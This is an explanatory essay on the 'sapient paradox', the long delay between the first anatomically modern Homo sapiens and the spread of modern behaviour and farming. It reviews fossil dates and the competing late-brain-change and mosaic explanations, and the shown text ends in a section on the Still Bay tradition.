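# The Long Delay Between Modern Human Anatomy and Modern Human Behavior

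## The puzzle and its dates

*Homo sapiens*, the species of all living people, first appears in the African fossil record roughly 300,000 years ago. For most of the time since then, its members lived by hunting and gathering, and most of what they left behind is stone tools. Art, ornaments and complex tools became common only sometime between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. Farming and settled villages began after about 12,000 years ago, and cities came several thousand years later. People with skeletons much like those of living humans therefore went a very long time without doing most of what now seems typically human, and researchers disagree about why.

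The archaeologist Colin Renfrew raised the question in 1996, developed it in a 2008 paper and named it the "sapient paradox". His most compact version, from a short talk, is *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (Renfrew 2013), which puts the origin of our species at around 200 ka (thousand years ago) and its dispersal from Africa at around 60 ka. He granted that Africa has early signs of "mind", such as the shell beads and the piece of ochre with an incised grid from Blombos Cave in South Africa, at about 70 ka, but he thought them meagre. He saw little radical change in behavior until farming, villages and towns, apart from the painted caves of France and Spain and a few outliers. He asked why, if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago, the period of rapid construction began only 10,000 years ago.

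Renfrew had two names for the parts of this story. In the "speciation phase" the species took its biological form. In the "tectonic phase" change came from culture, and above all from new ways of working with the material world. (The word has nothing to do with continental plates here. It goes back to the Greek for carpenter.)

An earlier lecture, Renfrew's *Becoming Human* (2006), explains why the slow start is a puzzle. People in Asia, Australia, Europe and the Americas all have the same capacity for language, although their ancestors separated after leaving Africa 60,000 to 50,000 years ago. This is hard to explain unless the people who left already had the capacity. If they did, a child born today would differ very little in innate ability from one born 60,000 years ago, and genetic change cannot explain why only the child born today grows up among cities and writing. The argument is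 a good one, but it gives only the latest date by which the capacity could have evolved. The dispersal does not show whether people already had it at 200 or 300 ka.

### Two gaps under one name

The phrase "sapient paradox" covers two delays. The first runs from the earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils, at about 300 to 200 ka, to widespread and lasting complex culture, at about 100 to 50 ka. The second runs from then to farming, villages and cities, after about 12 ka.

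Authors, including Renfrew, shift between the two delays. In his 2006 text, the tectonic phase starts with the dispersal from Africa, so the wait before it is the first delay. In his 2013 talk, the same phase is only 10,000 years old, so the wait covers both delays. The psychologist Merlin Donald (2009), in *The sapient paradox*, a review of the volume that contained Renfrew's 2008 paper, dated speciation to at least 100 to 70 ka and the tectonic phase to the last 10,000 years. This gave him a gap of "well over 50 000 years", most of which belongs to the second delay. The philosophers of science Meneganzin and Currie (2022), in *Behavioural modernity, investigative disintegration & Rubicon expectation*, use Renfrew's name for the first delay alone. The paradox also appears in work far from archaeology. The review *The Odyssey of Dental Anxiety* states that human DNA has been much the same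 since 100,000 years ago and that culture exploded about 20,000 years ago, dates that fit neither delay.

Loose dating explains some of this, but there is also disagreement about which change mattered most. In an interview for the website Edge, Renfrew said that the new stone tools of 40,000 years ago did not greatly impress him. He thought a visitor from space who compared the hunter-gatherers of 30,000 years ago with those of 50,000 or 100,000 years ago would probably not have judged the later group cleverer, since it had built no pyramids or temples. Donald took the opposite view, suggesting that the tectonic phase could begin with the first boats or the first painted caves. The approach to modern life then looks more gradual, although he agreed that change sped up dramatically about 10,000 years ago.

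The distinction matters because an explanation can account for one gap but not the other. If a genetic change around 50 ka gave people some new mental ability, it might explain why the first delay ended, but not why another 38,000 years passed before anyone farmed. The end of the last ice age may well explain why farming is so recent, but it doesn't explain why people were threading shells at 70 ka and, judging by the finds so far, not at 250 ka.

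### The fossils and their ages

The early dates come from three African sites. *The age of the hominin fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (Richter, Grün and colleagues, 2017) dated flints that had been heated in ancient fires. Heat releases the energy stored in a stone's crystals, and natural radiation then slowly builds it up again, so the amount stored today shows how long ago the stone was heated. The flints gave an average age of 315 ± 34 ka for the tools and the human bones found with them. The wider range of 383 to 247 ka that also appears in print is the same result with the error doubled. A separate measurement on a tooth from one of the human jaws gave 286 ± 32 ka, which is why some authors quote the lower figure.

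Blackwood, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Regional variability in the Acheulian to Middle Stone Age transition*, use the tooth date alongside dates for two other finds: Florisbad in South Africa at 259 ± 35 ka, and Omo Kibish in Ethiopia at possibly as much as 233 ± 22 ka. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* matches a layer of volcanic ash above the Omo fossils to a large eruption of the Shala volcano, and dates the eruption. The fossils lie under the ash and must be older than it, so the Omo date is a minimum. Given the margins of error, the order of the three sites is uncertain, and "about 300 ka" is a round number for a date that could be tens of thousands of years earlier or later.

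These people are usually called "anatomically modern humans", meaning that their skeletons fall within, or close to, the range of living humans. Fossils from before 200 ka qualify largely because the definition includes "close to". According to Scientific American, the face, lower jaw and teeth from Jebel Irhoud match *Homo sapiens* in size and shape, but the braincase is elongated like that of archaic humans rather than round like that of living people. The news report in Science, *World's oldest Homo sapiens fossils found in Morocco* (2017), describes a face that tucks under the skull and, on one partial skull, thin brow ridges, but it calls the teeth "very large", as in more archaic species. The Florisbad skull also has a mixture of old and new features.

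*New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin* (Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless assigned the Moroccan fossils to *Homo sapiens*. The paleoanthropologist John Hawks told National Geographic (2017) that this was "going a step too far", because it stretched the species to fit a new category of "early modern humans". *Pan-Africanism vs. single-origin of Homo sapiens* still lists the skulls from Omo Kibish and from Herto, another Ethiopian site, at about 160 ka, as the earliest accepted fully modern ones. The date of 300 ka therefore marks the start of a lineage, and the whole modern skeleton came later. Whether the change in brain shape affected thought is an open question.

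The starting date has moved considerably within a scholarly generation. Renfrew's 2006 lecture dates the emergence of the species to "some 200,000 years ago" on one page and "more than 100,000 years ago" on another, while Donald's review gives at least 100 to 70 ka. A start near 100 ka agrees with the skeletons from Qafzeh and Skhul in Israel, which *Deciphering African late middle Pleistocene hominin diversity* lists as early *Homo sapiens* at 130 to 100 ka and 117 to 88 ka. The figure of 200 ka rested on Omo Kibish, whose best fossil was then dated to about 195,000 years ago. As late as 2013, *Earliest Stone-Tipped Projectiles from the Ethiopian Rift* named Omo Kibish and Herto as the sites of the earliest *Homo sapiens*. New dates from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco then pushed the origin back by another hundred thousand years, as the Max Planck Society's *The first of our kind* announced. Researchers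 had found one of the site's jaws in the 1960s, and dating the flints almost doubled the earlier age estimates for the fossil layers.

Each revision lengthened the first delay. Counted to 50 ka, it grew from 50,000 years to 150,000 and then to 250,000, though this required no new findings about behavior. The case for calling the fossils modern is also weakest for the added years. Someone who shares Hawks's doubt and starts with the Omo Kibish fossils gets a delay of about 180,000 years, while starting with Herto gives 110,000.

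### The archaeological periods and the trait lists

Archaeologists divide this time by tools, and the divisions differ between Africa and Eurasia.

| Period | Where | Rough dates | Typical finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Stone Age (later part: Acheulian) | Africa | until about 300 ka, later in places | handaxes and cleavers |
| Middle Stone Age | Africa | about 300 ka to 50–30 ka | flakes and blades from prepared cores |
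| Later Stone Age | Africa | from roughly 50 ka | small stone tools, beads |
| Upper Paleolithic | western Eurasia | from roughly 50 ka | blades, bone tools, ornaments, cave art |

A prepared core is a stone that the toolmaker shapes in advance so that a single blow removes a flake of the planned form. All four periods fall wholly or mostly within the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages. Farming began in the Holocene, the warmer and steadier epoch that followed about 11,700 years ago.

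Richter and colleagues pointed out that the Middle Stone Age began at about the same time as *Homo sapiens*, so early members of the species did not simply keep using the old tools. But the change was slow. According to Blackwood and colleagues, prepared cores appear among Acheulian tools in eastern Africa well before the Middle Stone Age proper, and people in some regions kept making handaxes long after it had begun. In the interior of South Africa, the first assemblages without handaxes date to about 291 to 279 ka. At Amanzi Springs, near the south coast, Blackwood's team excavated the site and dated the start of the Middle Stone Age there to 230 ± 18 ka.

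The other end of the first delay is harder to date because it depends on what counts as "behavioral modernity". The idea developed in Europe. Renfrew recounts that until about the 1980s, anthropologists spoke of a "Human Revolution" and focused on events some 40,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals there. Stone tools changed at that point, and bone tools and shell ornaments appeared. Cave painting followed, at Chauvet in France more than 30,000 years ago. Many scholars suspected that complex speech, and perhaps human self-consciousness, had also arisen then.

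Archaeologists then turned the contents of these Upper Paleolithic sites into checklists. Meneganzin and Currie list the common entries as blades, composite tools, worked bone, antler and ivory, raw materials brought from far away, seasonal movement to follow resources, engravings, sculptures and paintings, musical instruments, personal ornaments and systems of notation. Archaeologists counted a population as behaviorally modern only if its remains showed this package. Because these checklists came from one region in one cold period, they partly measure how closely other people's belongings resemble those of Ice Age Europeans. In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks published a list that better reflected the African record, and later critics have objected to trait lists of any origin.

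A more neutral standard, which Meneganzin and Currie credit to the philosopher Kim Sterelny, counts behavior as modern if it falls within the range of foragers whom ethnographers have observed. Recent foragers, who had no cities and mostly no farms, are as behaviorally modern as anyone. On this standard, people were already modern when the second delay began, so the question is why modern people everywhere went on foraging for so long. "Delay" may even be the wrong word for some groups. Renfrew stressed that there was no uniform path of progress, and that Aboriginal Australians developed a rich culture while continuing to hunt and gather.

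There is also no agreed date for the end of the first delay. Among the models that Meneganzin and Currie compare, those with an abrupt change date it to about 40 ka in Europe, 50 to 45 ka in Africa, or 80 to 60 ka in southern Africa. The choice among these dates alone changes the length of the delay by up to 40,000 years.

### How long the delays were

If the first delay ran from 300 to 50 ka, it lasted 250,000 years. That is about 8,900 generations at 28 years each, which is a reasonable assumption. The second delay, from 50 to 12 ka, lasted 38,000 years, or about 1,360 generations, less than a sixth as long as the first. About 430 generations have passed since the first farmers.

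These time spans are very long compared with recorded history, but much less so compared with the rest of the Stone Age. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* describes the handaxe as possibly the main tool type from 1.5 million to 100,000 years ago. That is 1.4 million years, or 50,000 generations assuming the same generation length. Blackwood and colleagues also report that Acheulian technology lasted for more than a million years before it declined. By that standard, a quarter of a million years of slow change is normal, and the rapid change that followed is unusual. Donald similarly finds the recent acceleration especially puzzling given that earlier humans took hundreds of thousands of years to master fire and toolmaking.

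The comparison with handaxe makers does not resolve the puzzle, because most of them belonged to other species with different brains, and nobody expects them to have painted caves. The slow change among early *Homo sapiens* counts as a delay only if they were already capable of what their descendants did, and the rival explanations differ on whether they were.

One explanation for the delay is that a late change in the brain, perhaps a mutation around 50,000 years ago, gave people abilities that earlier *Homo sapiens* had lacked. Another is that there was no single delay, because the elements of modern behavior appeared and disappeared in different parts of Africa from early on, and seem late only because researchers judge them by a European standard and the record is patchy. Some researchers argue that populations were too small and scattered to keep and spread what individuals invented.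 Others attribute the delay to the Pleistocene climate, whose cold, dryness and sudden swings broke up populations and made farming impossible. Renfrew and others argue that culture took time to build because each new tool, institution or idea depended on earlier ones.

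## The view that the brain changed late

The first of these explanations holds that early *Homo sapiens* had modern skeletons but not yet modern minds. On this view, the capacity for modern behavior appeared much later and people used it almost as soon as they had it, so there is no first delay to explain.

### Klein's argument

The archaeologist Richard Klein is the best-known defender of this view. His *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (1995) lists ten changes he sees in the record between 50 and 40 ka. Several are on the usual checklist, such as worked bone, art and stone brought from far away. He adds that tools became more standardized and began to differ noticeably between regions and periods, and that people buried their dead more elaborately, built huts and proper hearths, fished, settled the coldest parts of Eurasia, and became about as numerous as later hunter-gatherers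 in similar places.

Klein credits the Africans of 100 to 60 ka with flaking stone skillfully, apparently lighting fires at will, collecting minerals that could serve as pigment, sometimes burying their dead and regularly eating large mammals. But Neanderthals did these things too, and Klein argues that the two populations behaved very similarly. He calls the early Africans "cognitively human, but not cognitively modern".

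Klein bases his case for a change in the brain on two observations. First, selection for better brains drove much of earlier human evolution, and some earlier advances, such as the first stone tools about 2.5 million years ago, roughly coincided with growth in brain size. Second, bodies and behavior both changed slowly, more or less together, until about 50 ka, after which bodies hardly changed while behavior changed faster and faster. Klein thinks the simplest explanation is a neural change that made people more inventive. Brains had reached roughly their present size before 150 ka, so the change must have been in their organization.

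He considers the alternative that people had long had the ability and that some social or technical change led them to use it. He finds this more circular because it doesn't explain why society or technology changed so suddenly. The objection is fair, but his own theory has a similar gap. Mutations are random, so the theory gives no reason to expect one at 50 ka rather than at almost any other time.

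The theory fits the geography. Neanderthals may have replaced the early modern people of Israel at about 80 ka, but when modern people expanded again after about 50 ka, the Neanderthals disappeared. The oldest securely dated ornaments that Klein knew of in 1995 were ostrich eggshell beads from Enkapune ya Muto in Kenya, at about 46 ka. Similar signs of modern behavior appeared in southeastern Europe around 43 ka and in western Europe 2,000 to 3,000 years later, the order one would expect if Africans carried a new ability with them.

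Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016) suggest in *The acheulean handaxe* that the form of handaxes was partly under genetic control. In experiments, people who copy an object typically miss its dimensions by 3 to 5 percent, and the errors build up with each round of copying. Over nearly 1.5 million years, handaxes should therefore have drifted much further in form than they did. If genes did help to control their form, the makers could not have changed their tools much without changing biologically. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to start a debate, and it mainly concerns earlier species.

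### Game, shellfish and tortoises

Klein also argues that people before 50 ka were poor at getting food and therefore few in number. In Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002), he compares two groups who used the same caves on the South African coast. The first, from about 120 to 60 ka, hunted eland, a large, docile antelope, but almost never the more dangerous buffalo, and they did not fish. The second, who arrived about 20 ka, hunted both animals and fished.

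The evidence on human numbers comes from the sizes of the shellfish people collected. Klein and Steele (2013), in *Archaeological shellfish size and later human evolution in Africa*, measured limpets and turban shells from ancient rubbish heaps. These animals can take a decade or more to reach full size. Where many people collect them, few survive that long and the average size falls. The same species are larger today on South African shores where the law protects them. On the Hawaiian island of Moloka'i, one kind of limpet became smaller after Polynesians settled around 1200, then larger again when European contact led the human population to collapse.

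The median length of goat's eye limpets ranges from 69 to 78 mm in Middle Stone Age layers at Klasies River and Blombos Cave, and from 56 to 67 mm in Later Stone Age layers along the same coast. Tortoises on the west coast also tend to be larger in the older sites, and since they live on land, a change in the sea would not explain their size. Black mussels show no such difference, which is consistent with collecting as the cause, because mussels grow quickly and new ones spread from below the tide line, so collectors have less effect on their size.

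Klein and Cruz-Uribe (2016), in *Large mammal and tortoise bones from Elands Bay Cave (South Africa)*, give the method some independent support from another site on the west coast. They infer from tortoise size that collectors at Elands Bay Cave were most numerous about 10,000 years ago, when the density of debris also points to heavy use of the cave. However, although the shells at Klipdrift Cave are smaller than Middle Stone Age shells at Blombos, *Shellfish exploitation during the Oakhurst at Klipdrift Cave, southern Cape, South Africa* finds no robust sign that a larger population was responsible, and suggests that local conditions may have slowed their growth. Thompson and Henshilwood (2014) also point out that most studies of the tortoises have simply assumed that people caught them.

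The larger problem is that the south coast shell comparison cannot date the rise in the number of collectors. The Later Stone Age shells all come from the last 12,000 years, while the Middle Stone Age shells are about 60,000 years old or more. The comparison suggests that there were fewer collectors before 60 ka than after 12 ka, but the rise could have come at 50 ka, 30 ka or 12 ka. Klein and Steele place it near 50 ka because people were then spreading out of Africa.

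They used their results mainly to argue against the idea that population growth produced the early beads and engravings of southern Africa, and the results are some evidence against it. We can learn much less from them about the brain. If a mutation made people better foragers, the population would be small before it and large after it, but population growth from any other cause would produce the same pattern.

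### What might have changed

Several researchers have tried to specify what the neural change was. The psychologist Frederick Coolidge and the archaeologist Thomas Wynn proposed in 2005 that a mutation had enlarged working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and work on at once. Someone who invents a snare, for example, has to think about the animal's path, the strength of the cord and the action of the trigger together, perhaps with none of them in view. A person with less working memory might still become an expert toolmaker through practice, but would find it harder to combine old skills in new ways.

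This matches what Wynn and Coolidge (2008) observe about Neanderthals, who made the same kinds of tools for 200,000 years without altering the basic components. The proposal also requires only a modest evolutionary change. Working memory varies among living people, and part of the variation is inherited, so selection could have acted on it. But a lack of new tools is weak evidence of a small working memory, since people may keep a design because it works or because they rarely meet anyone with a different one.

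Extra working memory might not help much by itself. Gabora and Smith (2018), in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution*, imagine an early human who can think of a thorn and the sun together instead of one at a time, and suspect this would mostly cause confusion. Remembering the thorn in detail, as something sharp that tears flesh, would be more useful, because those details connect it with hunting and might suggest an arrowhead. They think this finer memory came more than two million years ago.

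To explain the later change, they propose "contextual focus", the ability to shift between two ways of thinking. In the associative mode, a person lets ideas run together and notices unusual connections. The focused mode is for working through one idea logically and improving it. Someone stuck on a problem can switch to the associative mode to find a new approach, then to the focused mode to make it work.

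Gabora and Smith tested the idea with a computer model in which simple agents invented actions and copied the best actions of their neighbors. Contextual focus made the agents' actions better and more varied, but only if the agents already had the richer kind of memory, and it helped most just after the task changed. The model shows that such an ability could speed up cultural change, but not that people at 200 ka lacked it. Gabora and Smith also date the African transition to about 100 ka. This fits the early ornaments better than Klein's date does, but they must still explain why modern behavior took so long to become common.

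Other proposals focus on language. Klein suspected that the key change made rapid, fully grammatical speech possible, and he saw speech as an aid to thought as well as to communication. The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky argue in *Why Only Us* (2016) that a slight rewiring of the brain produced an operation called Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can then be joined to something else. "Pierced" and "shell" make "pierced shell", which combines with "find" to make "find pierced shell", and so on without limit. In their view, the first person with this ability could use it to plan and reason even with nobody to talk to, and speech came later.

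Berwick and Chomsky expect Merge to have appeared in one step because it either applies to its own results or doesn't. That inference seems hasty, since the ability might have come in stages. People could have made good use of two-word phrases long before they could build longer ones. Berwick and Chomsky's proposal also gives little basis for predicting when art should appear, because private thought leaves no physical evidence such as beads.

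### Tattersall's unused capacity

The paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall agrees that symbols came late, but he thinks the brain was ready much earlier. *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens* (Tattersall, 2008) begins with the large differences between human and Neanderthal skeletons, from the skull to the pelvis. He attributes them to a short burst of genetic and developmental change, already visible in fossils from 200 to 150 ka, and thinks it probably altered the brain as well. In his view, the new brain could support symbolic thought, but people did not use it that way until they "discovered" the possibility through culture, most likely by inventing language.

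Tattersall regards this as ordinary evolution. New features arise by chance, so they cannot arise for their later uses. For example, the ancestors of birds had feathers for millions of years before any of them flew. He also points out that people at one site in Israel controlled fire long before it became a regular part of human life about 400,000 years ago.

Tattersall's account avoids a difficulty in Klein's. If a mutation at 50 ka gave some people symbolic thought, they must have replaced other *Homo sapiens* with identical skeletons across the Old World in a very short time. Tattersall considers this possible but unlikely. He also disputes the premise that bodies and behavior used to change together. *Homo ergaster*, the first species with roughly modern body proportions, at first kept making the same simple flakes as its predecessors, and handaxes came later. If new tools have seldom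 arrived with new species, a mismatch between anatomy and behavior at 50 ka is not unusual.

The comparison with feathers shows only that an old feature can take on a new use. Feathers could keep an animal warm before they helped it fly, so they were useful all along. Tattersall's view requires either that the brain could already support symbols but was used for something else, or that this capacity arose as a side effect of other changes. Both are possible, but the comparison does not show that either happened.

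Tattersall also has to explain why the wait for language was so long. On his dates, it lasted from 200–150 ka until roughly 100–75 ka, or about 1,800 to 4,500 generations. When new schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together in the 1970s and 1980s, the children created a sign language within a few decades. The comparison is imperfect because they grew up among adults who already had language, but it makes it hard to believe that language-ready children went without a language for thousands of generations. Klein's complaint about releasing events applies here, because Tattersall does not say why no group invented language earlier or why one finally did.

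### What each version predicts

The proposals lead to different predictions about fossils, genes and artifacts. Their proponents state some of these, and the rest follow from the proposed dates and causes.

| View | Skulls | Genes | Artifacts | Neanderthals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | no visible change at 50 ka | a useful variant spreads to everyone's ancestors about 50 ka | a full package appears in Africa, spreads and lasts | lacked the ability |
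| Coolidge and Wynn | little or no visible change | variants that affect working memory | inventions that combine many parts or steps | skilled but seldom inventive |
| Gabora and Smith | no change in size needed | a change after 200 ka, if the cause is genetic | more varied and inventive culture from about 100 ka | lacked it, or used it less |
| Berwick and Chomsky | little or no visible change | a small change before living populations separated | symbols at some point after the change | lacked Merge |
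| Tattersall | the change comes with the modern skeleton | main changes by 200–150 ka, none needed later | symbols appear late, perhaps patchily | lacked the capacity |

Klein expected skulls to provide little evidence, because the organization of a brain leaves so few marks on bone. His late date makes the spread of the genes harder to explain, since every living population has the ability, including African groups whose ancestors began to separate long before 50 ka.

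Neanderthals are a harder test of this view. At the Grotte du Renne in France, excavators found bone ornaments and the remains of huts together with teeth that look Neanderthal. Klein was tempted to conclude that Neanderthals had copied their new neighbors, but he found it "a major puzzle" why, if they could imitate modern culture, more of them didn't do so and survive. If Neanderthals did have symbolic minds, either the capacity evolved twice or both they and *Homo sapiens* inherited it from a shared ancestor, and in the second case no late mutation is needed to explain it.

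### The early finds

The main objection to a change at 50 ka is that many of its supposed results are older. *An improved chronology for the Middle Stone Age at El Mnasra cave* lists pigments, shell beads, bone tools and engraved objects from northern, southern and eastern Africa, dated between about 150 and 50 ka. *Climate, Environment and Early Human Innovation* reports that people at Blombos were taking more fish and marine mammals by about 90 ka, although Klein had said that such people could not fish. Klein himself pointed to stone tools in Australia that might be 60,000 years old. Their makers had crossed at least 80 km of open sea, and he conceded that it would be hard to deny them an essentially modern capacity for culture.

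These behaviors also come and go. The Still Bay and Howieson's Poort, two South African toolmaking traditions that together date to about 85 to 65 ka, gave way to less distinctive tools. A useful mutation that has spread through a population should not disappear and return. A mutation at 50 ka would also be too late to explain the early beads. If it came before them, something else, such as population, climate or the loss of knowledge, must explain why people stopped making them, and that cause would then account for much of the delay.

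Klein replies that the early finds are too few and too doubtful. Small objects can slip down into older layers, and damage to a bone or stone can look like a design. To accept early art or other modern behavior, he would need fairly large numbers of clearly patterned objects from well-documented layers. The barbed bone points from Katanda in the Congo, dated to about 90 ka or earlier, troubled him in 1995. By 2002 he was arguing in Stanford Magazine that they showed less wear than the animal bones around them and might have come from a younger layer. He said a few fine pieces could be the work of "an occasional premodern Leonardo". Stone Pages' *Larger populations triggered Stone Age learning* (2009) reports that he still regarded the examples from before 50 ka as misdated or open to other interpretations.

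His standard of proof is reasonable, and some individual finds may fail it. Shell beads from both ends of Africa are harder to dismiss. Tattersall dates those from Blombos to about 75 ka and those from the Grotte des Pigeons in Morocco to about 82 ka. Klein and Steele acknowledged in 2013 that such objects had convinced most specialists that Middle Stone Age people were cognitively modern. Their own shellfish evidence also weakens the argument from rarity. It suggests that populations were small, and a small population would have left fewer beads even if its members were as capable as people today.

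A lasting change of the kind Klein predicts appears at Panga ya Saidi, a cave on the Kenyan coast. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* reports that stone tools there became much smaller at about 68 ka and stayed small through the next 15 layers of occupation. But small tools are weak evidence of a new kind of mind, and the change came nearly 20,000 years before Klein's proposed mutation.

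## The view that there was no single delay

The early beads and bone tools that count against Klein's date have led some archaeologists to conclude that the first delay is largely a mistake. They argue that modern behavior looks late only when researchers require every trait on a checklist drawn from Ice Age Europe to appear at once.

### African precursors

The case goes back to *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), in which Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks reviewed the African evidence for behaviors that had supposedly appeared across the Old World between 50 and 40 ka. They found blades, very small stone tools, bone tools, pigment and decoration in the Middle Stone Age, tens of thousands of years earlier. They also found signs that people of that period fished, specialized in hunting particular animals, moved into new regions and obtained stone from far away.

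These things appeared at sites far apart in space and time, so McBrearty and Brooks concluded that Africans had assembled the modern way of life gradually and later took it to other continents. Klein also thinks that modern behavior began in Africa, but he disagrees with them about when it began and how quickly it developed.

McBrearty and Brooks grouped their evidence under four abilities, which Meneganzin and Currie list as abstract thinking, planning, innovation and the use of symbols. The finds from Katanda show how they inferred such abilities from objects. Scientific American's *The Morning of the Modern Mind* reports that Brooks and John Yellen found elaborate barbed bone harpoons at three sites there. Discover magazine adds that catfish bones littered the site, nearly all from fish the size of spawning adults. Brooks inferred that people came every year for the spawning season and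 made harpoons for it, which means they planned their food months ahead.

Skeptics replied that her dating methods were experimental and that nobody had found such tools elsewhere. McBrearty and Brooks expect early innovations to be scattered, so the lack of similar tools is not a serious problem for their theory. But a misdated find could also look like a scattered early innovation, so Katanda supports the theory only if the date is correct.

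McBrearty and Brooks also narrowed the gap by reconsidering when *Homo sapiens* began. In 2000, the earliest fossils generally accepted as *Homo sapiens* were a little over 100,000 years old. The Middle Stone Age was much older and began at about the same time as fossils that some researchers assigned to *Homo helmei*, a species defined from the Florisbad skull. If these people looked and behaved enough like us to count as *Homo sapiens*, the species and its new tools appeared together at 300 to 250 ka. The Jebel Irhoud fossils, since dated to about 315 ka, fit this well. Older fossils lengthen the delay only if modern behavior is taken to start with art rather than with the new tools.

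The oldest evidence for their view comes from Kenya. McBrearty and Tryon (2006) report blades, grindstones and pigment from the Kapthurin Formation that are more than 285,000 years old. At Olorgesailie, a team that included Brooks excavated sites between about 320,000 and 295,000 years old. *Long-distance stone transport and pigment use in the earliest Middle Stone Age* reports that the people there made prepared cores and points, took red pigment from iron-rich rocks and used stone from at least 25 to 50 km away.

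Smithsonian Magazine's *Colored Pigments and Complex Tools Suggest Humans Were Trading 100,000 Years Earlier* treats the stone as a sign of trade. That is possible, but people could also have walked 50 km and carried the stone home themselves. It is also uncertain which species carried the stone. When the team published its results, the earliest evidence of *Homo sapiens* in eastern Africa was only about 200,000 years old.

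Other archaeologists accept the early start but doubt that the change was gradual. Meneganzin and Currie report Francesco d'Errico's objection that McBrearty and Brooks still took their list from particular places, mainly Middle Stone Age Africa and to a lesser extent Upper Paleolithic Europe, without comparing a wide range of human societies. Mixing the two records could also create a false impression of steady progress. If some items on a list come from late European sites, African sites closer to them in age may match the list better, even if behavior did not change gradually.

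### The main finds

The table gives the main finds that researchers use as evidence of early modern behavior in *Homo sapiens*.

| Age | Site | What people made or used | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 320–295 ka | Olorgesailie, Kenya | red pigment, stone from 25–50 km away or more | species uncertain |
| before 285 ka | Kapthurin Formation, Kenya | blades, grindstones, pigment | species uncertain |
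| at least 142 ka | Bizmoune, Morocco | shell beads | minimum age |
| about 90 ka | Katanda, Congo | barbed bone points | may be younger |
| about 82 ka | Grotte des Pigeons, Morocco | shell beads | Tattersall's date |
| about 78–71 ka | Blombos, South Africa | engraved ochre, shell beads, bone tools | Still Bay layers |
| at least 67.8 ka | Liang Metanduno, Indonesia | hand stencil | minimum age |
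| about 60 ka | Diepkloof, South Africa | engraved ostrich eggshell | some dates for the layers are older |
| at least 51.2 ka | Leang Karampuang, Indonesia | painted scene with a pig | minimum age |

The engraved eggshell from Diepkloof bears directly on Klein's demand for large numbers of patterned objects. In 2010 Pierre-Jean Texier and his team described 270 engraved fragments, with the same few designs repeated many times. Neither accidental damage nor one gifted individual would produce so many repeated designs. *Characterizing the Late Pleistocene MSA Lithic Technology of Sibudu, KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa* includes engraved eggshell among the southern African finds that have led researchers to rethink the origin of modern behavior since the late 1990s.

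The Indonesian paintings are outside Africa and older than any known paintings by *Homo sapiens* in Europe. Researchers date them by analyzing the thin mineral crusts that form over the paint. Uranium in a crust decays at a known rate, so the amount of its decay products shows when the crust formed, and the painting underneath must be older. In 2026 Griffith University announced that a hand stencil in the cave of Liang Metanduno, on an island off Sulawesi, was at least 67,800 years old. Someone had narrowed the fingers of the outline, making them look like claws. Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia* mentions another stencil nearby, from about 60,900 years ago.

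The minimum ages can rise without any new discovery. *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* describes a method that uses a laser to date very small areas of crust. Applying it to a hunting scene on Sulawesi raised the scene's minimum age from 43.9 ka to 50.2 ± 2.2 ka. The date in the paper's title is for a different scene, which shows human-like figures interacting with a pig.

If the Griffith team is right that *Homo sapiens* made the 67,800-year-old stencil, a mutation at 50 ka was not necessary for painting. The stencil's makers had already left Africa, so either they took the ability with them or it developed separately in Asia. But the stencil moves the earliest known cave art back by only about 15,000 years, and it is not evidence of what people were doing at 200 ka.

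### A mosaic with stops and losses

In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) draw on two more decades of excavation. They agree with McBrearty and Brooks that there was no sudden revolution and that modern human behavior began in Africa. But when they reviewed the evidence region by region, they found that innovations started at different times and lasted for different periods, rather than increasing steadily across the continent. They also found long stretches of little change and few signs that later developments built on earlier ones.

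Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will also abandon the idea of a modern "package". Decades of research have failed to find a point after which a population had every item on the checklist, as we would expect if the items belonged together. They see no direct link between these behaviors and a change in the brain. In their view, people across Africa had similar mental abilities but expressed them differently, depending on local history and, above all, on population size and contact between populations. The notes to their interview with the podcast Many Minds (2023) suggest that these abilities have been in place for the last few hundred thousand years.

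Nicholas Conard proposed a global version of this idea. *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* summarizes his model, in which modern behavior had several origins, on different timescales and not only in Africa.

Stone tools changed at different times in different regions. People at Mieso in Ethiopia were still making Acheulean tools about 60,000 years after the Middle Stone Age had begun elsewhere in eastern Africa, according to *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene*. In West Africa, tools changed little for a very long time. People in Senegal were still making Middle Stone Age tools about 11,000 years ago, when the first farmers were working in western Asia.

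Nobody thinks that the people who made these simple tools in Senegal at 11 ka had premodern brains, so similar tools at 150 ka do not show that their makers had limited minds. This is probably the best argument for the mosaic view, but it is not evidence that people at 250 ka had modern minds.

Showing that innovations came and went independently also requires good dates. American Scientist's *Human History Written in Stone and Blood* explains that uncertain dates have long made it hard to compare the stemmed stone points and pierced shells of North Africa with finds from the south. If two dates could each be wrong by 10,000 years, we can't tell whether people at opposite ends of Africa wore beads at the same time. The long persistence of old tools in West Africa is a safer example because the difference in time is so large that dating errors matter less.

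### The Still Bay and Howiesons Poort

The best-known example of innovation and loss comes from southern Africa. Toolmakers of the Still Bay tradition made thin stone points by removing flakes from both faces. At Blombos, they heated some of the stone to make it easier to work and finished the points partly by pressing off small flakes, which gives more control than striking them off. *Techno-Cultural Characterization of the MIS 5 (c. 105 – 90 Ka) Lithic Industries at Blombos Cave* dates the Still Bay layers there to about 78 to 71 ka. These layers also contained engraved ochre, shell beads and bone tools, and some of the bone tools were engraved too. Some of the techniques may have developed from methods found in the cave's older layers.

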